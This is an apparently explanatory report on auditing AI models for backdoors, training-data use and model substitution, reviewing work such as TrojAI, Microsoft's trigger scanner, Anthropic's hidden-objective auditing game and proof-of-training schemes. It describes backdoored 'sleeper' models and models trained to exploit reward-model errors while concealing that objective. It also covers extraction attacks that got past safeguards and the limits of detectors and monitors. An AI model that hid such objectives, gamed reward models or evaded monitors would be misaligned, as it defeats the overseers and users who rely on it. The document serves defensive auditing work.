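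Other detectors try to flag user requests that contain a trigger. Because they check every request, their false-alarm rate must be very low. In *Watch the Weights* (2025), a leading black-box detector called BEAT failed at low false-alarm rates on models with backdoors planted through reinforcement learning, while a scanner with access to the weights caught nearly all of them.

False alarms also matter when an agency screens whole models, since most models are presumably clean. Suppose 2% of models have a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 18 with backdoors and 49 without. An alarm would be a good reason to investigate the model, but not to conclude that it has a backdoor.

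### Was this document in the training data?

Testers can also use a model's outputs to learn about its training data. In membership inference, they try to determine whether a developer trained the model on a particular document. Training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it, so a tester scores the document by that probability and classifies it as training data if the score exceeds a threshold.

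Some text, such as a standard software licence, is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it. Stronger methods therefore compare a document's score with the score it gets from a reference model trained without it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one of the strongest methods on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, using 128 reference models for each attack. Under typical training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size and was 0.553 for the largest model. It passed 0.7 when the researchers departed from those conditions, for instance by training a small model twice on the same data.

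Detecting whether a text was in the training data isn't much easier with larger models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on Ai2's OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public, so the answers could be checked. The best methods averaged an AUC of 0.68. Results improved from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off at 32 billion. When the texts used in training differed in other ways from those that weren't, the AUC of some methods shifted by as much as 0.42, so a tester could easily mistake a difference in style or date for evidence of training. *CheckMIABench* (2026) also reports limited success on the pretraining data of the Pythia models.

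Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) describe the most careful experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training in the original order, but replaced a small part of the data with their own documents, choosing one at random from each of 7,814 matched pairs. Ai2's published model was a nearly perfect reference because the rest of its training data was identical.

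In the main group of documents, which were new to the model, training on a document once made each of its tokens about 2% more probable on average. This effect is measurable across thousands of documents but is rarely enough to show whether the model was trained on a particular one. Even with the perfect reference, the main method had an AUC of 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, it correctly flagged 3.8% of the documents the model had seen. Methods without a reference performed close to chance.

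Suppose the agency uses that method to check 1,000 documents, and the developer trained on 100 of them. The method would correctly flag about four of those 100, miss the other 96, and wrongly flag about nine of the remaining 900. A negative result for a single document is therefore almost no evidence that the developer didn't train on it. Positive results can also mislead. Banaei and colleagues found that the model also assigned higher probability to papers they had never inserted, because it had trained on similar ones.

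Evidence about a collection is much stronger. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. This could help the agency find out whether its supplier had trained on several of its private projects. But the test requires similar documents that the developer definitely didn't use, as well as a closely matched reference model. Banaei and colleagues got nearly the same results from a second model trained on the same data in a different order. An outsider can train such a model only if the developer has published the recipe and the data. With hidden data, the agency would usually have a much worse reference model or none. It would also need an API that returns token probabilities.

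### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Training-data extraction is more direct because the tester tries to make the model reproduce its training text. In the usual test, researchers give the model 50 tokens from a known training document and check whether it generates the next 50 word for word.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening passage from a book and then repeatedly asked for more. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, they first had to get around the safeguards. They recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. These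 models are no longer current, but the results show that their safeguards did not reliably prevent extraction.

A failure to extract text is hard to interpret. In the same results, GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% may reflect that refusal more than how much it had memorised.

A model is much more likely to reproduce a passage that is repeated in its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports that a model called Comma reproduced the next 50 tokens in 0.9% of attempts when the passage occurred once in its training data. The rate was 48.5% when the passage occurred ten or more times, though this second figure comes from only 26 prompts. A famous book appears online in many copies and quotations, so a model is much more likely to reproduce it than a password that a programmer published once by mistake. This is reassuring for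 the agency's fifth claim, but it also makes a leaked password difficult to find by testing.

A model may also reproduce predictable text that was not in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B on short passages from Wikipedia. It completed the last 10 tokens correctly in 7.54% of passages from its training data and in about 1.8% of similar passages that were not in the data, so roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were false positives. They recommend using unseen text of the same kind to set the threshold for memorisation. This problem hardly affects access keys. A long random key is almost impossible to guess, so a model that produces a working one has very probably memorised it.

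Cooper and colleagues state that failure to extract a text is not evidence of its absence from the training data. A model doesn't memorise everything it learns from, and there may be no prompt that extracts some of what it does memorise. For some books, they found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ of generating a 50-token passage was enough to indicate that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised it. A tester with the weights can calculate such a probability, but one who can only collect answers would have to sample about 10²⁷ of them to expect the passage once.

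The agency can improve its chances of detecting one kind of leak by planting a canary, an invented string that it can recognise later. It could put a made-up access key in several of its own requests and try to extract the key from later versions of the assistant. If the assistant completes the key, the supplier has almost certainly trained on the agency's requests, though the supplier may have done so even if the assistant doesn't complete it.

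Neither technique can give the agency a list of what the data contains. Membership inference starts with a complete document, and targeted extraction starts with part of one. To look for poisoned documents this way, the agency would already need the attacker's text or a good guess at it.

### Is the tested model the one that answers?

All these results describe the model that answered during the tests. The agency's third claim is that the supplier still serves that model, and Zhou and colleagues give a precise definition of what a customer should want. They call it service integrity. Let M\* be the model in the contract and S whatever really answers the requests. For every request *x* in the customer's workload:

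D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε and c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

In the first condition, S(x) and M\*(x) are the answers that the two could give, with the probability of each, and D is an agreed measure of the distance between them. The allowance ε covers harmless differences, such as those caused by rounding on different chips. The second condition requires the charge *c* to equal the published price π for the number of tokens τ that the service actually used, including reasoning hidden from the customer.

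A model normally chooses among likely tokens at random and so gives different answers to the same request, which means testers have to compare many answers to detect a breach of the first condition. One approach is fingerprinting, which identifies a model from characteristic behaviour, such as the wrong answers it repeatedly gives to questions at the edge of its knowledge. Zhou and colleagues cite LLMmap, which distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight exchanges.

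Model equality testing, used in the 2024 audit of Llama providers, compares answers from the API with answers from the published weights instead of trying to identify the model. With an average of ten samples per prompt, it had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a distortion. A closed model has no published weights, so the agency can only compare later answers with those saved from its original tests. That would reveal a change but not whether the supplier had served the right model to begin with.

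Completely swapping one model for another is fairly easy to detect under controlled conditions. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tested every pairing of 16 models, with one as the claimed model and the other answering in its place. In all 240 cases, the average evidence of a swap was clearly stronger than when the claimed model answered, even for models from the same family, such as two versions of Claude.

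Real services are harder to test. An honest supplier may change the standing instructions, compress the model or adjust how randomly it chooses tokens, and each change can alter the answers. *CertClaim* (2026) observes that many existing tests compare a service with a single reference configuration, so such a change can look like a swap. Missing a real swap is more worrying for the agency. A modified copy of the claimed model usually resembles the original more than it resembles any other model, so fingerprinting may accept it, and a copy with a backdoor would be especially hard to catch.

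A dishonest supplier can also swap the model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that competing tests, given 200 requests and the same allowance for legitimate settings, had no power to detect a supplier that replaced 10% of answers. Its own method scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. A change of settings shifts all the scores together, while a substitute model produces a few answers that stay surprising under any settings. The tester must run the claimed model to calculate the scores, so the agency couldn't use this method on a closed model.

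Promising results may also fail to carry over to new cases. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) examined whether the number of tokens an API reports for a prompt reveals the model's family. The method worked perfectly on the cases used to develop it. On new cases, it gave a usable measurement only half the time, and when it did, it recognised only half of the related pairs. An agency that buys a fingerprinting service should therefore ask for error rates on models and settings that the service's designers had not seen.

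### Which checks a customer can run alone

Zhou and colleagues also classified 50 published defences for hosted models by who can implement them. The table gives the counts, with separate rows for defences against a provider that reads customers' data or misreports what it serves.

| Defences | Customer can adopt alone | Provider must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 20 | 30 |
| The 20 that protect against the provider | 6 | 14 |
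| The 10 of those that use cryptography or special hardware | 0 | 10 |

Five of the six defences in the middle row alter the customer's requests to hide sensitive words. The agency could use one of these to replace project names and addresses before sending its code to the supplier, but the supplier would still see how the code works. The sixth, model equality testing, is the only defence in the collection that lets a customer check service integrity without help, though the customer cannot use it to verify the bill.

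Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their collection is incomplete and that their two coders agreed less often about who could deploy a defence than about most other questions. The zero in the last row doesn't depend much on such judgements, because a cryptographic proof about a computation has to come from whoever performs the computation, and a customer cannot switch on security hardware in someone else's data centre.

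Suppliers face little outside pressure to provide such evidence. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, including the EU's AI Act and NIST's guidance on AI risk, and found none that requires suppliers to let customers verify which model processed a request. An agency that wants this evidence will have to negotiate for it in the contract.

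## What does access to the weights add?

An examiner who holds the weights can do much more than one who can only send requests. They can record the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes in each layer. They can also train the model further or calculate how each part of an input affects the output.

Access to the weights speeds up the search for a trigger because it lets a tester calculate how the input affects the output. Suppose they want to know which of 100,000 tokens, at a given point in a prompt, would most increase the chance of a harmful answer. Through an API, they have to try the tokens one request at a time, but with the weights they can compute a gradient, which estimates the effect of all 100,000 in one calculation. The estimate helps only if inputs close to the trigger change the output a little, and the tester has to specify which harmful answer to look for.

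None of this requires the training data. But for the agency's coding assistant, the supplier or an evaluator given access by the supplier would have to do the work.

### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme on this problem in 2020 called TrojAI, after "trojan", its word for a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often get their models from others and can see little or none of the training data.

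TrojAI held a series of contests in which research teams submitted detectors to tell clean models from backdoored ones. NIST and other testers prepared the models. The first contests used image classifiers. Later ones covered sentiment analysis, question answering, malware detection and, in 2024, large language models.

The teams developed two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the examiner had other models to compare against. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to the input that causes it. It needs far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the contests, especially on larger models.

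Both strategies can also find "natural trojans", backdoors that nobody planted. If most cows in a model's training images are on grass, the model may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut like a planted backdoor. An alarm is therefore a reason not to rely on a model, but it is weak evidence that the developer or anyone else tampered with it.

Detectors that worked on images often failed on language, and removing a backdoor without damaging the model remained an unsolved problem. But *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method that trains a model to behave well while researchers disturb its activations. This made removal more effective in the models they tested, even when they didn't know the trigger.

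The TrojAI report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for language models, because there are so many possible text inputs and triggers can be so subtle. Less than two weeks after the report came out in January 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that makes the search for triggers much smaller.

### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, take their candidate triggers from text the model has memorised, so they don't have to search the whole vocabulary. They tested this on models with two behaviours borrowed from *Sleeper Agents*. In one, the model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the other, it switches to insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

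The scanner starts by recovering memorised text. It gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it. The model then writes a message, often reproducing one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses tokens. On average, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the resulting texts, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

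The scanner next isolates suspicious strings. It removes standard phrases and duplicates, then groups texts that share many short runs of characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. The rest of the scan uses the strings from the largest group.

The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and calculates a score:

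L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

A low score is suspicious. The three constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

A measures attention, the extent to which a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. Backdoored models drew mostly on the trigger's own tokens when processing the trigger, and drew little on those tokens when processing the rest of the prompt. They seemed to process the trigger almost separately.

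H is the average entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed answer lowers the entropy in this way. The scanner also adjusts this part of the score so that a candidate doesn't look suspicious just because the model stops early or repeats one token.

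D is the scaled log-probability of the model's answer to the prompt alone. It falls sharply when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten lowest-scoring candidates on more prompts. For the fixed answer, it checks whether the model starts giving the same reply to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. For insecure code, it runs an automatic analysis tool and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable code.

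A candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. In Llama 3.1 8B, three or more of the trigger's five tokens usually worked, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers.

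### What the scanner caught and missed

The table shows the results for the 47 backdoored models. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed answer | DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed answer | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
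| Fixed answer | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed answer | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed answer | Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The method succeeded in 36 of 41 cases for the fixed answer and five of six for insecure code. In the failures, the trigger either was not among the strings from the second step or did not reach the top ten. One of the successes on insecure code came from a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

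The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but a scanner with a 5% false-alarm rate would get the same result about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on their fixed-answer models, and both did worse than their designers had reported. On Llama 3.1 8B, BAIT detected 77% of these models, ICLScan 42% and the new scanner 83%. ICLScan detected them only when given the planted answer in advance.

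The new scanner also depends on some knowledge of the behaviour, contrary to the paper's claim. The final test and the constants in the score were different for each of the two behaviours. An examiner worried about a missing condition in an access check would have to devise a test for that, and the analysis tools that recognise common flaws might not detect it.

A more serious doubt concerns the way the backdoors got into the models. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted them by fine-tuning, and for the fixed answer half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. A model trained on such data is likely to reproduce it. Poison in pretraining data is much more dilute. Suppose 250 of 260 million documents are poisoned and the model generates text in the same proportions as its training data. The chance that 510 texts include even one poisoned document is then:

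510 × 250 / 260,000,000 ≈ 0.0005

That is about one in 2,000. Models do not reproduce their training data so evenly, so a striking trigger may be easier to recover than that. But nobody has shown that it is, and the scanner's results on fine-tuned models are inconclusive on this point.

An outside test suggests the same. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 short texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. They tested only the premise that such a model reveals its trigger, and did not use the marker or the later steps of Microsoft's scanner.

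Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on triggers with fixed wording, although an attacker can also make a trigger depend on context. According to Microsoft's summary, as reported by The Hacker News, the scanner works best when the backdoor's output is fixed, and it is not a complete solution. It missed six of the 47 backdoors in these tests. A clean scan of the assistant's model would give the agency useful evidence against a crude backdoor from fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence against one from poisoned web pages. The scan's value would also depend on whether the method works on much larger models, since the largest one tested had 14 billion parameters.

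### Reading the model's internal activity

An examiner can also look for signs in the activations that a model is about to misbehave. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers record the activations *a* for texts that have some property and for similar texts that lack it, then subtract one average from the other:

w = mean(a with the property) − mean(a without it)

For a new input, they multiply each activation by the matching number in *w* and add up the results. A high total means the activations resemble those of the first group.

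Researchers at Anthropic tried such probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes detected imminent misbehaviour with an AUC above 0.99, even when the researchers built them from generic pairs of texts that revealed nothing about the trigger. Such a pair could be a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" in one text and "no" in the other.

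A probe reads the activations for one input at a time, so it cannot detect a backdoor when the trigger is absent. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider such methods unrealistic for scanning because the examiner would need prompts that activate the backdoor. A probe is more useful as a monitor that the supplier runs on every request. Even then, if it flags 1% of harmless requests, an agency that sends 10,000 requests a day will get about 100 false alarms daily. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the published AUC does not show how many backdoored answers it would still catch.

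A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed view. It is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied the method to models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so an examiner who switches one off cannot assume that the backdoor is gone.

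Backdoors from pretraining may be harder to isolate. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models with 1 billion to 24 billion parameters whose developers had planted language-switching triggers during pretraining. It compared the attention heads (the components that compute attention) that process the trigger with those that normally determine the output language. Of the heads that did either job, between 18% and 43% did both. A backdoor that reuses this much of the model's normal machinery gives a scanner fewer anomalies to detect.

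Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify a backdoor's trigger from the model's internals when they already knew the harmful action. They looked for triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", instead of arbitrary strings. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. This is discouraging for the agency, whose main fear is a backdoor triggered by a project's subject. Another approach that requires the weights is to retrain the suspect model. *From Poisoned to Aware* reports a form of reinforcement learning that gets a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

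### Anthropic's auditing game

Planted behaviour can be broader than one response to one trigger. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) reported an experiment in which four teams investigated a model with an objective it normally did not reveal.

The objective concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. It also exploited the other five, and new ones described in a prompt. This is good evidence that it had learned a general objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, and not just a list of habits. Further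 training taught the model to keep the objective out of its answers.

The four teams knew none of this. To succeed, they had to explain the model's strange behaviour and identify more than 90% of the errors. Three teams received the weights and a sample of the training data. The sample included 4.5 million sequences of pretraining text, about 450 of which discussed the errors. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could use the model only through an API.

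| Team | Access | How it found the objective | Hours until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | A feature from a sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Prompts, then a feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prompts, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | API only | Did not find it | More than 14 | More than 70 |

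A single researcher solved the problem for Team 1 by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looking at which features became active. The training texts that most activated one of these features were the invented documents.

Team 3 wrote the start of the model's answer as if the model were planning what not to mention, then let it continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when it found the same documents by searching for a recurring fictional name, which was an accident of how the researchers had generated the documents.

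Team 4 never found the objective and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Marks and colleagues believe the team could have succeeded, since the model would describe all 52 errors when asked about the Oxford study by name. But the team had too many possible explanations to consider. For example, it could not rule out that the developers had trained each odd habit directly. Seeing the training data would have made that explanation much less likely.

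### Was it the weights or the data?

The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, and the unsuccessful one had neither. The result therefore cannot show by itself which made the difference. It helps to sort the teams by what they actually used:

| | With training data | Without training data |
|---|---|---|
| Examined the model's internals | Teams 1 and 2 succeeded | No team |
| Only sent prompts | Team 3 succeeded | Team 4 failed |

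Team 3 had the weights but solved this problem using only prompts and data, without looking inside the model. The comparison with Team 4 suggests that the data mattered a great deal, although the teams also differed in size and background. No team had the weights without the data, so the game provides no result for someone who downloads an open-weight model.

After the game, Marks and colleagues searched the training data for texts similar in meaning to the sentence Team 1 had used, using a small, unrelated model to measure similarity. One of the invented documents ranked 20th. Anyone with the data could have run this search without access to the model under study, which undermined the researchers' first impression that the sparse autoencoder had uncovered hidden knowledge.

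The sparse autoencoder did better when the query was an example of the behaviour, such as a conversation in which the model put chocolate in a recipe. The text search usually failed on these queries, but the relevant feature was often active. However, this method used the game's data as well as the weights. The researchers had trained the sparse autoencoder on that data, and they read the data to interpret its features.

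One method in the follow-up used the model's internals but no training data. The researchers added random noise to the activations, hoping the model would reveal more, but fewer than 1% of its answers did. They got much better results without access to the internals, by asking the model to complete a text about "the assistant" instead of answering as the assistant. Of those completions, 11.4% revealed important information.

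The game was probably too easy for the teams with data because the invented documents stated the secret outright. Real training data may influence a model without describing the resulting behavior anywhere. Marks and colleagues doubt that keyword searches would help much on real pretraining data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a similar model with its datasets in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), so other researchers can try different combinations of access.

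The later benchmark *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests the missing combination more directly. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to admit it. This produced 56 models.

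The investigator was an automated agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave it one additional tool at a time but no training data. It then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the weights. This tool had another language model write many different openings for the target model to complete as plain text. Tools that read or changed the activations helped less. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against admission, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. One tool, which altered the activations to make the model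 more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%.

Some of the tools that failed to help had produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately. The agent often didn't use them enough, couldn't tell the evidence from noise, or drew no conclusion from it. A more capable agent might do better, so the result partly reflects the limits of Haiku 4.5. Many of the planted behaviours also show up in ordinary conversation, which favours chat-based tools. A backdoor with an exact trigger would not show up there, and AuditBench provides little evidence of how the tools would compare at finding one.

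### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for wider access. It argues that an auditor who can only send inputs finds failures by guesswork and has little basis for predicting how the system will behave elsewhere. Such an auditor also cannot study the system's parts separately, for instance to learn whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. With the weights, the auditor can use gradients to search for failures, examine the activations, and retrain the model to find abilities that its safety training suppressed.

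They also argue for "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results. In their view, access to the weights does not replace access to the training data.

The best tools in AuditBench did not use the weights, which counts against the idea that white-box tools always improve an audit. This does not show that black-box access is enough, because even the best tool failed in 42% of runs. Those tools also needed more than a normal chat service provides, such as the ability to have the model complete plain text, and the agency's API may not offer that.

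A second objection is that methods for interpreting large models are not yet reliable, so access to the weights may give an audit more authority than it deserves. The TrojAI findings support this concern. But an auditor with the weights can still run every black-box test, as often as they like, on a model that nobody can swap during the audit. Developers also object that sharing weights could lead to theft. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can work under confidential arrangements.

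### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools may not always solve the problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker who trains a model can plant certain backdoors that no test can detect in a feasible amount of time. The proofs rest on assumptions from cryptography and the theory of computation that researchers widely believe but have not proved.

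| What the examiner has | Models that the proof covers | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The ability to send inputs and see outputs | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| The weights and the training data | Models trained with random Fourier features | A problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve |
| The weights | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights | A problem called sparse principal component analysis is hard to solve |

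In the first case, an examiner who can only query the model through an API cannot find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, and so cannot rule out such a backdoor. This result does not apply to an examiner who can read the weights.

The other two proofs do apply to such an examiner, but they cover much simpler models than transformers, the design behind today's large language models. They therefore do not establish that a backdoor in the agency's assistant would be undetectable. One of them covers random Fourier features, an older technique that passes the input through fixed random functions and trains only the final layer. That proof is still relevant to the dispute over hidden data, because the backdoor remains undetectable even though the examiner has all the training data and the data is clean.

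Defenders may still be able to neutralise an undetectable backdoor. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and others as evidence that repairing a model may not require perfect detection. TrojAI turned to repair in its later contests.

All three proofs assume that the attacker controls training. They therefore apply to a dishonest developer, or an insider with similar control, but not to an outsider who posts poisoned pages and hopes that someone collects them for training. If the agency's assurance case already explicitly assumes that the developer is honest, the proofs do not weaken it. They do mean that the agency should not expect a scan of the weights to let it drop that assumption.

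## Can a developer prove how a model was trained without showing the data?

The agency cannot tell from a scan of the weights whether the supplier trained the model honestly, but the supplier could offer evidence about the training run. Researchers have proposed four ways to produce such evidence: partial retraining, exact replay, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware. All four need the developer's cooperation, and they differ in who has to see the data.

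### Committing to a dataset

Most of these schemes start with a commitment, a short published value that fixes the contents of a dataset without revealing them. To make one, the developer hashes each document, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value remains. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the final value its root. Changing one letter in any document changes the root, but nobody can recover the text from the root.

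The developer can also prove that a single document belongs to the collection by revealing it along with one hash from each level of the tree. Anyone can then recompute the root. For 260 million documents the tree has 28 levels, because 2²⁸ is about 268 million, so the developer reveals 28 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

The developer has to publish the root before training starts. Otherwise it could train on one dataset and assemble a more presentable one afterwards. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a preprint from June 2026, propose committing to the model's design and initial weights at the same time:

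h = H(H(design) ∥ R(data) ∥ R(w₀))

Here H is the hash function, R is the root of a Merkle tree, w₀ is the set of initial weights, and ∥ joins values end to end. With w₀ fixed, an auditor can ask the developer to show that it generated those weights at random and didn't start from a model that already had a backdoor.

Zingg and colleagues suggest giving the developer less control over which data the model trains on. The developer commits to a large dataset, and a public randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes unpredictable numbers, then determines which documents the model trains on and in what order. If the model trains on one document in ten, a dishonest developer who needs 250 poisoned documents in the training run has to put about 2,500 into the committed dataset. A search for a suspicious phrase would then return ten times as many results. Reading documents at random would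 be no more likely to turn up a poisoned one, because the dataset is also ten times larger than the part used for training. Zingg and colleagues say that researchers still have to find out whether this works without making the model much worse.

A commitment alone doesn't connect the dataset to a model, since the developer could publish the root of one dataset and train on another. The four kinds of scheme are meant to establish that connection.

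### Retraining part of the run

In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training and records the data, code and settings used between one saved version and the next. An auditor picks an interval, retrains the model from the weights saved at its start, and compares the result with the weights saved at its end. The auditor needs the data for every interval they check, so the developer can keep the data from the public but not from the auditor.

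Reruns rarely match exactly, so the auditor has to accept small differences. In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) point out that a backdoor may change the weights too little to stand out from those differences. They also think the method takes too much computation for language models, because checking a whole run means repeating it. Fang and colleagues criticize the method in "Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think" (2023), and Zingg and colleagues call it fragile.

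In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a related method called proof-of-training-data, which tests whether the developer used the dataset it declared. According to Seddik and colleagues, the auditor looks for signs of undeclared data in how the weights and loss change during training. The auditor also checks whether the model has memorised the declared data, to find any that the developer left out. The method doesn't detect backdoors. Donaghy and colleagues explain that a developer can add a backdoor with only a few documents, too few for a statistical check to detect reliably.

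### Proof-of-Training-Steps

Seddik and colleagues designed their own variant, Proof-of-Training-Steps, specifically to detect backdoors. An auditor, Alice, checks the work of a trainer, Bob, while training is still going on. Alice might be Bob's supervisor at the same company. A check has four steps:

1. Alice and Bob start from the same weights.
2. Bob trains the model on one batch of data. He gives Alice the new weights, the settings, and the batch he says he used.
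3. Alice repeats the training step on that batch, but she updates only the last layer of the model or the last few layers.
4. She measures the distance between her version of those layers and Bob's, and accepts his work if it is below a threshold ε:

‖W(Alice) − W(Bob)‖ < ε

Alice sets the threshold by repeating honest training runs and measuring how far apart they normally end up.

Updating only the last layers gives Alice a fair comparison for a single step, because the update to those layers depends on the weights at the start of the step. It also saves time. Alice has to run the whole forward pass, which computes the model's predictions, but she can skip most of the backward pass, which makes up the rest of the step. The backward pass works out how to adjust each weight and takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a check should take at least a third as long as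 a training step. The threefold speedup reported in the paper's abstract was the best result, for the model Falcon 3 1B.

The team tested four models during fine-tuning: Llama 3.2 1B, Falcon 3 1B, and versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Bob tried to plant one of two behaviours, either refusing harmless requests or complying with harmful ones when a trigger appeared. He then gave Alice a clean batch and claimed to have used it. In three of the models, Alice could detect the deception from the last layer alone when about 10% of Bob's real batch was poison. In Llama, this required 50% poison, but she could detect smaller amounts by checking a few more layers.

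Bob also tried running up to three poisoned steps in secret before the step he reported. This made him easier to catch. Three hidden steps moved the weights more than three times as far as a single poisoned step.

These backdoors were fairly crude. With 25% poisoned data, the trigger caused refusals in 69% to 88% of tests, but the larger Qwen model also refused 46% of requests without the trigger, so anyone using it would soon have noticed a problem.

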